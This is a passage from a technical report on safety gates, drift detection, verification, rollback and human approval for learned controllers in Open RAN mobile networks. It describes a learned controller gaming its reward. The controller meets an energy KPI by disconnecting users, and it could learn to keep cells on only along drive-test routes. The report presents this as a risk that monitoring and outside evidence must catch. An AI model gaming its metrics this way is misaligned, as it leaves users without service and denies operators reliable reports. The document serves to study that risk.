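Some changes are too large to correct this way, so OpenTwin also looks for drift, a lasting rise in the mismatch. Repeatedly checking a fixed threshold makes a false alarm more likely. In simulations without drift, a conventional test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate raised at least one alarm in 51 percent of cases when applied at each of 5,000 steps.

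OpenTwin accumulates evidence instead. In a simplified version, a running score starts at 1, and each new measurement multiplies it by

e^(z − 0.5)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the mismatch exceeds its normal level. A normal reading (z = 0) multiplies the score by 0.61, and a reading with z = 3 multiplies it by 12.2. Three such readings in a row bring the score to about 1,800, above an alarm level of 1,000.

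As long as the twin matches the network and large mismatches stay rare, the score's expected value never exceeds 1. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, no matter how often the software checks it. The full version combines scores for several sizes of drift. With its alarm level set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it raised false alarms in 2.3 percent of simulated cases.

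After an alarm, OpenTwin infers the configuration again and restarts the simulator. This is slow. Simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six users took about two minutes.

### Admitting an action only if its range is safe

Two minutes is far too long for an xApp to wait, so OpenTwin doesn't simulate each proposed action. It predicts the effect with a simple formula that starts from the calibrated measurements. If the action would put a cell with users to sleep, the formula adds that cell's traffic to the least-loaded neighbour's and lowers the users' predicted signal quality by a fixed amount. The prediction takes microseconds but may be inaccurate, so OpenTwin adds a margin for error before deciding.

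The margin comes from **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. Suppose the software has recorded 19 differences in size between predicted and actual throughput, and the operator sets an error budget of 10 percent. The margin is the 18th smallest of these errors. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 errors are sorted by size. It is no larger than the margin in the first 18 positions, so the true result has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the range.

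Suppose the predicted throughput is 12 Mbps and the operator's floor is 10:

| Margin | Predicted range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Mbps | 10.5 to 13.5 Mbps | Admit |
| 3 Mbps | 9 to 15 Mbps | Block |

The prediction is the same in both cases, but a record of larger errors leads the gate to block the action.

This works with any predictor, but *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) points out that a poor one can produce ranges so wide that the network has to set aside extra resources to stay within its limits. The number of past errors also limits how small the budget can be. With 19 past errors, it can't go below 5 percent. Simeone and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants 99.99 percent of users to have a delay below 1 ms. That leaves a budget of 0.01 percent, which would need at least 9,999 past errors.

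### Adapting the margin when the network changes

The calculation assumes that past errors are representative of the next one. If all 19 came from quiet nights, the margin could be much too small during a festival. OpenTwin therefore updates the margin after every decision:

new margin = max(0, margin + γ(miss − α))

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, α is the error budget, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a miss adds 0.45 to the margin and a correct range subtracts 0.05. One miss offsets nine correct ranges, so the long-run miss rate stays at or below about 10 percent even if conditions keep changing. In the example above, one miss would raise the margin from 1.5 to 1.95, and the gate would still admit a prediction of 12 Mbps. A second miss would raise the margin to 2.4, and the gate would block that prediction.

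The guarantee is useful only after many decisions. After T decisions, the miss rate can exceed the budget by up to (B + γ)/(γT), where B is the largest error the gate counts. If B is 20 and γ is 0.5, the possible excess is 4.1 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. After 30 decisions it is more than 100 points, so the bound does not limit the miss rate.

The budget also covers every decision, including those where the gate refuses an action and leaves the network unchanged. If the network stays unchanged in nine decisions out of ten and the twin predicts those results correctly, the gate could admit an unsafe sleep command in every remaining decision without exceeding a 10 percent budget. An operator would also need to know what share of the admitted actions proved unsafe.

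Past records can also mislead because controllers don't choose actions at random. If an xApp only puts a cell to sleep on quiet nights, its records contain little information about the effect of doing so on busy ones. Simeone and colleagues describe a correction that gives more weight to records from under-represented conditions. They apply it to a base station that had chosen between two schedulers according to traffic and signal quality. Ordinary conformal ranges could miss the queue lengths the other scheduler would have produced, while the weighted ranges had the intended guarantee.

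*What If We Had Used a Different App?* (2024) develops this kind of analysis for wireless networks. *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks* (2026) addresses confounding, where something that influenced the earlier choice also affected the KPI. Weighting cannot make up for missing records, such as when nobody has ever put the cell to sleep on a busy night.

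### What OpenTwin's caution costs

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate with an energy xApp that moves users with weak signals to better cells and puts a cell to sleep once its last user leaves. They counted an outcome as safe if cell load stayed at or below 50 percent and signal quality above −12 dB. At −12 dB, interference and noise are about 16 times stronger than the signal, so many operators would probably want a stricter limit.

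The false approval rate was at most about a tenth of the budget for every budget from 5 to 30 percent. In longer runs with a 5 percent budget, the gate wrongly approved an action in 0.16 percent of decisions in the worst scenario with drift.

The predicted ranges were less reliable than the approvals. They contained the true result 84 percent of the time when traffic drifted and 85 percent when it came in bursts, below the 90 percent target. These runs had only 27 to 35 decisions, too few for the margin to grow enough. Most of the misses did no harm because the gate had already refused the action.

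Zhang and colleagues then compared the gate with perfect foresight, meaning a controller that has the true outcome of every action in advance. The comparison used 210 pairs of runs with drift and a 30 percent budget:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe actions that the gate admitted | 47.0% |
| Achievable energy saving that it kept | 40.1% |
| Admitted actions that proved safe | 92.3% |

The gate rejected more than half of the safe actions, and about one in 13 of the actions it admitted was unsafe. These results came from the loosest budget tested, and savings fell as the budget became stricter. If perfect foresight could reduce the earlier district's energy use for the night from 120 to 105 kWh, keeping 40 percent of that saving would leave the district at 114 kWh, above the operator's target of 110. More accurate predictions would narrow the ranges and could recover some of the saving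 without a looser budget.

Refusing an action can also cause harm. OpenTwin leaves the network unchanged when no proposed action passes, even if one would improve service without reaching the floor, so it has the same weakness as a shield with no permitted action.

The researchers also tested the gate on real radio hardware, using one commercial 5G module and a device that weakens its signal by a chosen amount. With a minimum throughput of 30 Mbps, the gate approved signal reductions of up to 30 dB and refused 35 and 40 dB. When the researchers bypassed the gate, throughput fell below the minimum at 40 dB but stayed just above it at 35 dB, so only the 40 dB refusal was necessary. The test had no competing users or neighbouring cells, whose effects are harder to predict than the signal loss on a single link.

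### Settling conflicts when the twin may be wrong

When two xApps request different settings, the RIC has to choose one even if the twin is unreliable. COMIX doesn't check whether its twin is still accurate. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that adds this check.

In their test, an energy xApp requests a transmit power of 10 dBm and a throughput xApp requests 46. The twin scores 21 settings across that range by their throughput minus a weighted power cost. The software applies the best one, compares the predicted score with the measured one, and updates an average error:

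new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

The software follows the twin while the twin's average error is below 1. Otherwise, it uses the setting that has scored highest on the live network so far. If the twin's scores are always off by 2, the average error rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.02, so the software stops following the twin after two steps.

To simulate drift, Almohammedi and colleagues gave the twin a wrong value for the neighbouring cells' power. When this value was 10 dB too high and energy had a low weight, the method's settings scored on average 0.55 below the best possible score. A COMIX-style method scored 11.19 below, and total throughput was about 53 Mbps instead of 64. With a higher energy weight, the check helped less because the wrong value pushed the twin towards low power, which was already close to the best choice.

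The next table averages the results over seven energy weights and six levels of drift. The shortfall ranges from 0 for the best available setting to 1 for the worst.

| Method | Average shortfall | Throughput and power targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the twin only while it is accurate | 0.017 | 74% |
| Always grant the energy xApp's request | 0.046 | 100% |
| Always follow the twin | 0.159 | 72% |

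The fixed rule did better than always following the twin, and it needed no simulation. The rule met every target, but that result depends on the targets, which strongly favoured low power.

The test conditions favoured the new method. The twin and the "live" network were the same simulator with one value changed. The twin was also perfectly accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the software a good setting to fall back on. The researchers chose the threshold of 1 because it gave the lowest average shortfall in the same runs they reported.

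The fallback could go out of date on a real network. Suppose a high-power setting scores 70 on a busy evening, but the best possible score at night is 20, using low power. The software keeps only the highest-scoring setting, so the night-time setting could never replace the evening one. Almohammedi and colleagues assume that the best setting changes slowly, and note that older records may need to expire if it changes faster.

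### Moving a trained policy to a live network

Operators can also train a controller in a simulator before it goes live. In *Towards Practical Operation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Real-World Network Management*, Li, Madhukumar and colleagues (2024) tested this on a network of servers at three sites in Bristol, where agents assigned computing and link capacity to slices. Training from scratch on the testbed took 44.5 hours with five slices. Training in a simulator first and then fine-tuning on the testbed reduced exploration time by 44 percent and reached a similar final reward. If that reduction applied to the full 44.5 hours, about 25 hours of trial and error on the testbed would remain.

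Skipping the fine-tuning can hurt performance. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) reports that a slicing policy trained in simulation did worse when the researchers applied it unchanged to a real testbed. *Atlas* (2022) found that the mismatch between a simulator and a working prototype grew with user traffic and varied with how resources were allocated. A correction measured in light traffic could therefore fail when traffic is heavy.

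*Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much less reward a policy trained in a twin could get than the best policy for the real network. An operator could calculate this limit before deployment, but Zhang and colleagues note that it relies on data sampled in advance and doesn't use the mismatch observed while the network runs.

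*MORPH* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) studied how the source of training data affects a policy. The researchers trained three agents with the same algorithm but different throughput figures: measurements from a full 5G software stack, results from a radio simulator, and an equal mix of the two. The simulator is fast but leaves out signalling, retransmissions and processing delays. The measurements include these effects but cover few cases, so the researchers assumed that half the PRBs would give half the throughput.

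When all three agents ran on the software stack, the one trained on the mix of simulator and software-stack results had the lowest delay in a factory scenario, the highest broadband throughput in a stadium and the most connected devices in a smart city. Broadband users got worse service in the factory and the city, which is consistent with the reward's weights. Mixing reduces the simulator's error but does not remove it. For example, if the simulator gives 20 Mbps and the software stack delivers 14, the agent trains on 17, which is still too high.

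These tests had only one device active at a time and a loose delay limit of 400 ms. They therefore don't show how the agents would perform in a crowded cell, where *Atlas* suggests the mismatch would be larger.

Besides training in varied simulated networks, developers can narrow the gap between simulation and the real network by fitting the simulator to measurements from the target site. Lu and colleagues note that the fitted simulator can become less accurate when network conditions fall outside the range measured.

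A policy trained in a twin may still need a gate to filter its proposed actions. Zhang and colleagues trained a cell-sleep policy entirely on simulated episodes, with the safety limits included in its reward. The policy matched a hand-tuned rule and broke the limits less often. OpenTwin's gate, with a 30 percent budget, admitted only a fifth of the policy's proposals.

### Targets nobody wrote down

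The operator defines which outcomes are safe, and the gate checks its predictions only against that definition. OpenTwin's example signal limit applies to every user the network is serving but not to disconnected users, so it has the same gap as a reward that leaves them out.

OpenTwin's formula predicts that putting a cell with no users to sleep won't change the measurements. This prediction can be exactly right, and the gate will allow the action even if no other cell covers the area.

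A more accurate simulation wouldn't change the decision, because the gate has no coverage target to compare the simulated coverage map with. An engineer might notice the gap if the map showed it.

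## Checking and approving changes on live networks

A digital twin can predict what a command will do, but someone still has to check what happened. The base station may not have carried out the command, or the change may not have helped. If service gets worse, the operator needs a way to undo the change.

### Whether a command took effect

An xApp normally receives an acknowledgement over E2 that reports whether its command succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that this acknowledgement can be false. They tested a release of OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G software stack, in which every handler for E2 control commands returns success without calling the scheduler or any other function that could make the change. An xApp that tried to cut a slice from 20 PRBs to 10 would receive a confirmation while the slice kept all 20. If the xApp were still learning, it would then wrongly attribute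 the next measurements to the cut.

They also found the opposite error, in which the base station applied a change but the xApp received a refusal. Two versions of the E2 protocol encode the acknowledgement differently, so a RIC using one version read a "yes" from a base station using the other as a "no". An xApp that responded by repeating "add 5 PRBs" would add 10 in total. Repeating "set the quota to 25 PRBs" would leave the quota unchanged, which is a reason to prefer commands that state the final value.

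A message confirming that a base station has accepted a command can be accurate but arrive before the change takes effect. Hou and Yang sent 30 commands to a base station running OCUDU, another open-source stack, and recorded each step inside it. The base station accepted a command a median of 0.455 milliseconds before applying it. When they added a delay of 50 milliseconds, the gap grew to 50.9 milliseconds. The base station sent the final acknowledgement only after the change was complete, so in OCUDU that acknowledgement was good evidence that the command had been applied. The same kind of message is not evidence of this in the OpenAirInterface release, so an operator has to establish what an acknowledgement means for each vendor's software and each type of command.

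Waiting for acceptance before taking the next step can also look reliable by luck. In Hou and Yang's simulated tests, it protected all 30 runs that moved a phone and then put its old cell to sleep, but none of the 30 that moved PRBs between slices. The phone runs were safe only because a fixed delay made the cell go to sleep about 6.8 milliseconds after the phone had moved. A faster connection could have removed that margin.

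The best evidence comes from the part of the base station that makes the change:

| Command | Evidence that it took effect |
|---|---|
| Change a slice's quota | The scheduler holds the new quota and allocates PRBs accordingly |
| Move a phone | The phone's serving cell has changed |
| Put a cell to sleep | The cell's physical layer has entered sleep mode |

Zhang and colleagues used the first of these checks on srsRAN, a different open-source base station, with 51 PRBs available. The scheduler always allocated the share they requested, rounded down to a whole PRB. For example, a 30 percent quota gives 15 PRBs.

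This check works only when the slice has enough traffic. A slice with data for only 4 PRBs will use 4 whether its quota is 10 or 15. Hou and Yang avoided the problem by testing with one, two or four devices that always had data waiting. On a live network, the operator could read the scheduler's stored quota or wait until the slice is busy.

Comparing counters from different vendors is also risky, because the E2 measurement specification standardises how a base station encodes a report but lets each vendor decide how to calculate the figures. OpenAirInterface and the simulator behind OpenTwin shared only four downlink counters: active devices, the percentage of PRBs in use, the number of PRBs used and the volume of user data. Comparing the same base station before and after a change avoids most of this problem.

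### Monitoring the result

Correct settings don't guarantee good service, so run-time monitoring compares the KPIs with the intent for as long as the controller is active. Lu and colleagues list run-time monitoring and rollback among the things a learned controller needs before it can work in a production network.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a KPI crosses its limit, after users have already felt the effect. OpenTwin's drift detector can react earlier, though how much earlier depends on the size of the change. In simulation, it needed about 69 measurements to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, but only 2.5 to detect a shift of three standard deviations. At one report per second, that is more than a minute for the smaller shift and a few seconds for the larger one.

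Zhang and colleagues also ran the detector on the OpenAirInterface software with an emulated radio link, changing the traffic once in each of eight runs. The detector flagged five of the changes in the first report after they began, and it also flagged an unplanned failure of the traffic source. The other three raised no alarm. One happened while the twin was already restarting, and in the other two the twin's calibration adjusted to the new traffic.

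A twin should follow the traffic, but this means drift detection can't replace comparing the network's performance with the intent. If the hospital's delay rose slowly from 7 to 12 milliseconds and the twin tracked the change, its predictions would stay accurate and the detector would raise no alarm, even though the network had broken the 10-millisecond limit.

Other monitors inspect the controller's actions. The Runtime Safety Copilot, which Jawad, Munna and colleagues described in *IEEE Access* in 2026, is designed for control loops in the near-real-time RIC. The paper's title includes the phrase "predictive verification and fail-safe enforcement", and according to Zhang and colleagues the system screens actions against hand-written safety rules. Engineers can read and correct these rules, but unlike OpenTwin's gate, the rules don't come with an estimate of how often they will approve something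 harmful. The decision-tree verifier of Soundrarajan and colleagues is also meant to run beside learned xApps and give feedback in near real time.

### Returning to a known baseline

When monitoring finds a problem, the operator can restore the last settings that worked. This requires software that saves those settings before a change, watches the KPIs afterward and decides whether a bad reading is serious enough to reverse the change.

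Reacting to every bad reading would make the network unstable. Suppose noise alone pushes 5 percent of one-minute delay readings above the hospital's limit. Between 01:00 and 05:00, a rule that reversed the change after any single high reading would cause an average of 12 false alarms. If the noise is independent from minute to minute, a rule that required three high readings in a row would cause a false alarm on only about 3 percent of nights, but the software would take at least three minutes to respond to a real problem.

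Rollback can fail in the same ways as any other command. On the OpenAirInterface release, a request to restore the old quota would also return success and change nothing. Rollback steps must also run in the right order. For example, if a cell has gone to sleep, the software must wake it before moving its users back.

Rolling back a change may restore settings that are no longer right. Suppose one controller raises a cell's offset from 0 to 2 decibels, and another then raises it to 3 for a good reason. Reversing the first change by restoring the saved value of 0 also erases the second. VeraRAN's verifier accounts for this by treating a change as linked to any later rollback that might use settings saved before that change. An operator could instead restore a fixed safe configuration, such as all cells on, which uses more energy but doesn't depend on intervening changes.

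Some plans can stop partway instead. VeraRAN never counts elapsed time as evidence that a step took effect, and it blocked the next step in all 90 tests with missing or mismatched evidence. When a cell-sleep plan stops this way, only the energy saving is lost, but other half-finished plans can do harm, and rollback cannot restore a call that has already dropped.

### Evidence from outside the reward

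A monitor can consistently report success and still miss the failures described earlier, because a learned controller may have found a way to improve the reported KPI without improving service. If the controller was trained on that KPI, operators can't tell from a good reading alone whether it is working properly or gaming the metric.

Some invented figures show how little such a reading proves. An operator believes there is an 80 percent chance that its cell-sleep controller works properly and a 20 percent chance that it meets its target by disconnecting users. A working controller would meet the target on 95 percent of nights and a gaming one on 99 percent. After a night on target, the chance that the controller works is

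0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 79 percent

which is slightly lower than before. Now suppose the operator drives a van with test phones along the district's roads, and that a working controller would pass this test 95 percent of the time and a gaming one 20 percent. A pass raises the chance that the controller works to 95 percent, and a failure lowers it to 20 percent.

Drive tests can reveal lost coverage because the phones in the van take measurements even when the network doesn't count them. But the tests cover few places, and an afternoon test can't detect coverage lost while cells sleep from 01:00 to 05:00. If 5 percent of locations had lost coverage, a test of 60 locations chosen at random would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. If only 1 percent had lost coverage, the operator would need to test about 300 locations to have the same confidence of finding at least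 one.

Complaints cover more places but arrive late, and a quiet road may produce none. The operator can also look at KPIs that the reward leaves out. For example, if 30 phones connect within seconds of a cell waking up and none was on a neighbouring cell beforehand, they may have had no signal while the cell slept. Some of these phones will have been switched off or on another operator's network, so comparing with nights when the cell stayed on would help.

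Outside benchmarks are independent of any one controller. In TelecomTV's *Goodbye SON, hello rApps*, Francesco Pellegrini, responsible for radio network optimisation products at the Swiss operator Swisscom, cites the connect test, a comparison of operators that Swisscom had won nine times in a row. The result is evidence about Swisscom's whole network, but it can't show how much any one automatic function contributed or whether one road lost coverage.

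Any of these measures becomes a weaker check once a developer adds it to the reward. A controller trained on drive-test results could learn to keep cells switched on along the usual test routes, so the operator would have to keep changing the routes or hold some results back from training.

### TM Forum's autonomy levels

Operators describe their progress with a TM Forum scale from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). The middle column below follows the consultancy Analysys Mason's wording of Levels 1 to 4, and the last column applies each level to sleeping cells.

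| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatic | An engineer switches each cell off by hand |
| 1 | Runs a repetitive sub-task as configured | An engineer starts a script that switches off a list of cells |
| 2 | Operates some units by fixed rules in certain conditions | A cell sleeps when its load falls below 10 percent |
| 3 | Senses changes and adjusts itself within certain domains | Software changes the threshold as traffic changes |
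| 4 | Predicts, decides and acts across several domains, guided by service and customer experience | Software plans radio, transport and core capacity together to save energy while meeting service targets |
| 5 | Operates fully autonomously | People set goals but don't run the network |

These levels describe what a system can do, not who must approve a change or how to reverse it. The Level 2 rule in the table could run for years without anyone's approval, and an operator could still require an engineer to confirm each plan a Level 4 system makes.

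Average autonomy levels give even less detail. The Spanish operator Telefónica plans to reach an average of 3.75 by 2028 and Level 4 by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks*. Its indicator combines several network domains and countries. With four equally weighted domains, three at Level 4 and one at Level 3 would average 3.75, and the figure wouldn't show whether the radio network was the one at Level 3.

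Suppliers give different accounts of how automated operators' networks are. Huawei's *Level 4 Autonomous Networks Achieve Resilience, Optimization, and Agility* (2025) describes operators' adoption of Level 4 networks as "real action". Cisco's *Autonomous Networks for Service Providers White Paper* puts most operators at Level 2, still relying heavily on manual oversight. Both companies sell automation. Their statements can both be true if a few operators have Level 4 functions while most networks remain at Level 2.

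### What runs without approval

Swisscom's radio network is the clearest example of long-running automation. According to Pellegrini, the company introduced its first closed-loop function in 2017, using Ericsson's SON platform to control electrical antenna tilt. In a closed loop, software measures the network and makes the next adjustment itself. Swisscom later added automated management of cell outages and built its own platform for functions that needed more of its data.

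The move to rApps is much more recent. When Pellegrini spoke, Swisscom had begun to introduce rApps that detect unusual cell behaviour and uplink interference, along with an AI tool that explains the causes of anomalies. These tools inform engineers but don't change radio settings. An rApp that changes the shape of cells was due to begin validation in early 2026. Swisscom's well-established automatic tilt control is therefore not evidence that a learned rApp controls tilt there.

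Pearce (2026), in *Swisscom's route to autonomous networks starts with simplification*, reports on a talk in which Swisscom's technology chief, Mark Düsener, argued that operators must simplify their networks and build a common data foundation before pursuing autonomy. Swisscom had 15 separate IP networks about six years ago. It began merging them partly because of outages, and expects to have a single network in March 2027. In TM Forum's *How Swisscom keeps pace with AI innovation*, Düsener says Swisscom is exploring the use of AI agents to manage its network with Outshift, a part of Cisco, and notes that without automation underneath, agents "can only tell and they cannot act".

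Outshift claims that its agents and a digital twin recreated and prevented an outage that had already affected Swisscom's customers. Recognising a known failure in a twin is easier than predicting a new one, because engineers can make sure the twin includes whatever caused it.

Telefónica reports more autonomous functions, counting 12 Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025. Computer Weekly calls them fully operational but also describes some as still in deployment. They include automatic capacity planning, fault repair in IP networks, software upgrades in the 5G core, and finding the causes of 4G and 5G service problems in Germany. None of those listed sets radio parameters. Mobile Europe's *Telefonica achieves Level 4 autonomous networks in key use cases* gives the most specific result. At Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian operator, software detects and fixes 5G core faults, mostly poor performance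 in virtual machines, without human intervention, and the average repair time has fallen by 30 minutes.

In Fierce Network's *Telstra says network automation is something telcos 'have to earn'*, Regan Ireland of the Australian operator Telstra describes automating low-risk, repeatable tasks first while people remain accountable for policy and risk. Ireland expects that "there will always be a human in the loop" for policy, complex exceptions and difficult trade-offs. Telstra wants to remove the repeated checks and handoffs around those decisions, but engineers still have to validate some results by hand because of gaps in data between networks.

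On 2 March, Telstra (2026) announced a trial in which AI software detected an unplanned hardware outage and moved critical network applications to healthy machines. This took minutes instead of hours. The trial ran in a live cloud environment, but Telstra calls it a proof of concept. It didn't involve radio control. The table groups these cases by status.

| Operator | Function | Status | Changes radio settings |
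|---|---|---|---|
| Swisscom | Closed-loop antenna tilt | Introduced in 2017 | Yes |
| Swisscom | rApps that detect anomalies and interference | First introduction | No |
| Swisscom | rApp that shapes cells | Validation due from early 2026 | Yes |
| Telefónica (Vivo) | Repair of faults in the 5G core | In operation | No |
| Telstra | Moving applications off failed hardware | Proof of concept | No |

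Suppliers' performance figures need the same care. In the TelecomTV interview, Felipe Romero of Ericsson describes a test with an operator in the Americas, in which an Ericsson rApp ran in an area that another company's SON had already optimised. Romero reports a 3 percent gain in throughput and an estimate that the new approach could improve up to 75 percent of operational work. The throughput gain comes from the test, but it is hard to interpret without a control area or a measure outside the rApp's own goals. The 75 percent figure is a joint projection by Ericsson and its customer.

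Reports from November 2026 still describe fully independent decisions as a future goal. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and treats decisions without human intervention as a longer-term ambition. RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026) reports that the two companies are working towards systems that plan, validate and carry out changes safely. Telstra had earlier said "We are not there yet" about agents in the network, in TM Forum's *Telstra's autonomous network vision is built on ODA*.

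None of these statements gives a full list of changes that need approval or describes how the operator would reverse a change that failed. The controller's speed also limits what people can approve. An xApp that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so engineers can only approve its limits in advance. An rApp that adjusts 40 antennas once a night makes 40 decisions a day, and an engineer could review the few that affect a hospital or the only cell covering a road.

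Approving limits in advance makes records more important. Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its boundaries. TM Forum's *Telstra and Ericsson turn information into knowledge*, a sponsored article, also argues that operators need to audit agents' decisions. It describes Telstra's "knowledge plane", a shared store of network data, rules and policies. The knowledge plane can suggest that a broadcaster accept HD instead of 4K video when emergency services need capacity, but a separate system must choose and carry out a plan. A useful audit record would therefore link the suggestion, the approval, the command and the measurement confirming that the command took effect. An acknowledgement from the OpenAirInterface release would make such a record look complete even though nothing had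 happened.

### Certification and EU law

Lu and colleagues include the O-RAN Alliance's Open Testing and Integration Centres (OTICs) in the path to deploying learned controllers. The centres test whether a product conforms to an O-RAN interface specification, whether products from different vendors work together, and whether a complete system works from end to end. A product can earn a certificate for conformance and badges for the other two.

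OpenTwin's testbed shows why the second kind of test matters. Connecting a second vendor's base station and real radio hardware exposed seven defects, five of which can't appear when one vendor supplies everything. In one, the RIC's code treated an optional field as mandatory, so a message without it crashed the RIC and disconnected every base station. In another, the RIC crashed because a base station left the network during a session.

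However, interface tests wouldn't find a bad policy. A controller can use valid commands to switch off the only cell covering a road. Retraining can also change a controller's decisions without changing its interfaces, so an operator would need its own tests of behaviour after each update.

A controller's legal duties may depend on its intended use. The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure can include public mobile networks, but it is less clear which controllers count as safety components. The Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its introductory text on critical infrastructure is narrower and describes systems that directly protect the infrastructure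 or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

An xApp that divides spectrum between video and gaming probably falls outside both descriptions. A controller that can switch off a road's only cell is harder to classify. Its failure could block an emergency call, which fits the definition, but its purpose is to save energy. A learned shield that protects emergency coverage seems closer to both descriptions, so stricter duties could apply to it than to the controller it checks.

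Those duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were to apply to this category from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the date in the Act's current text.
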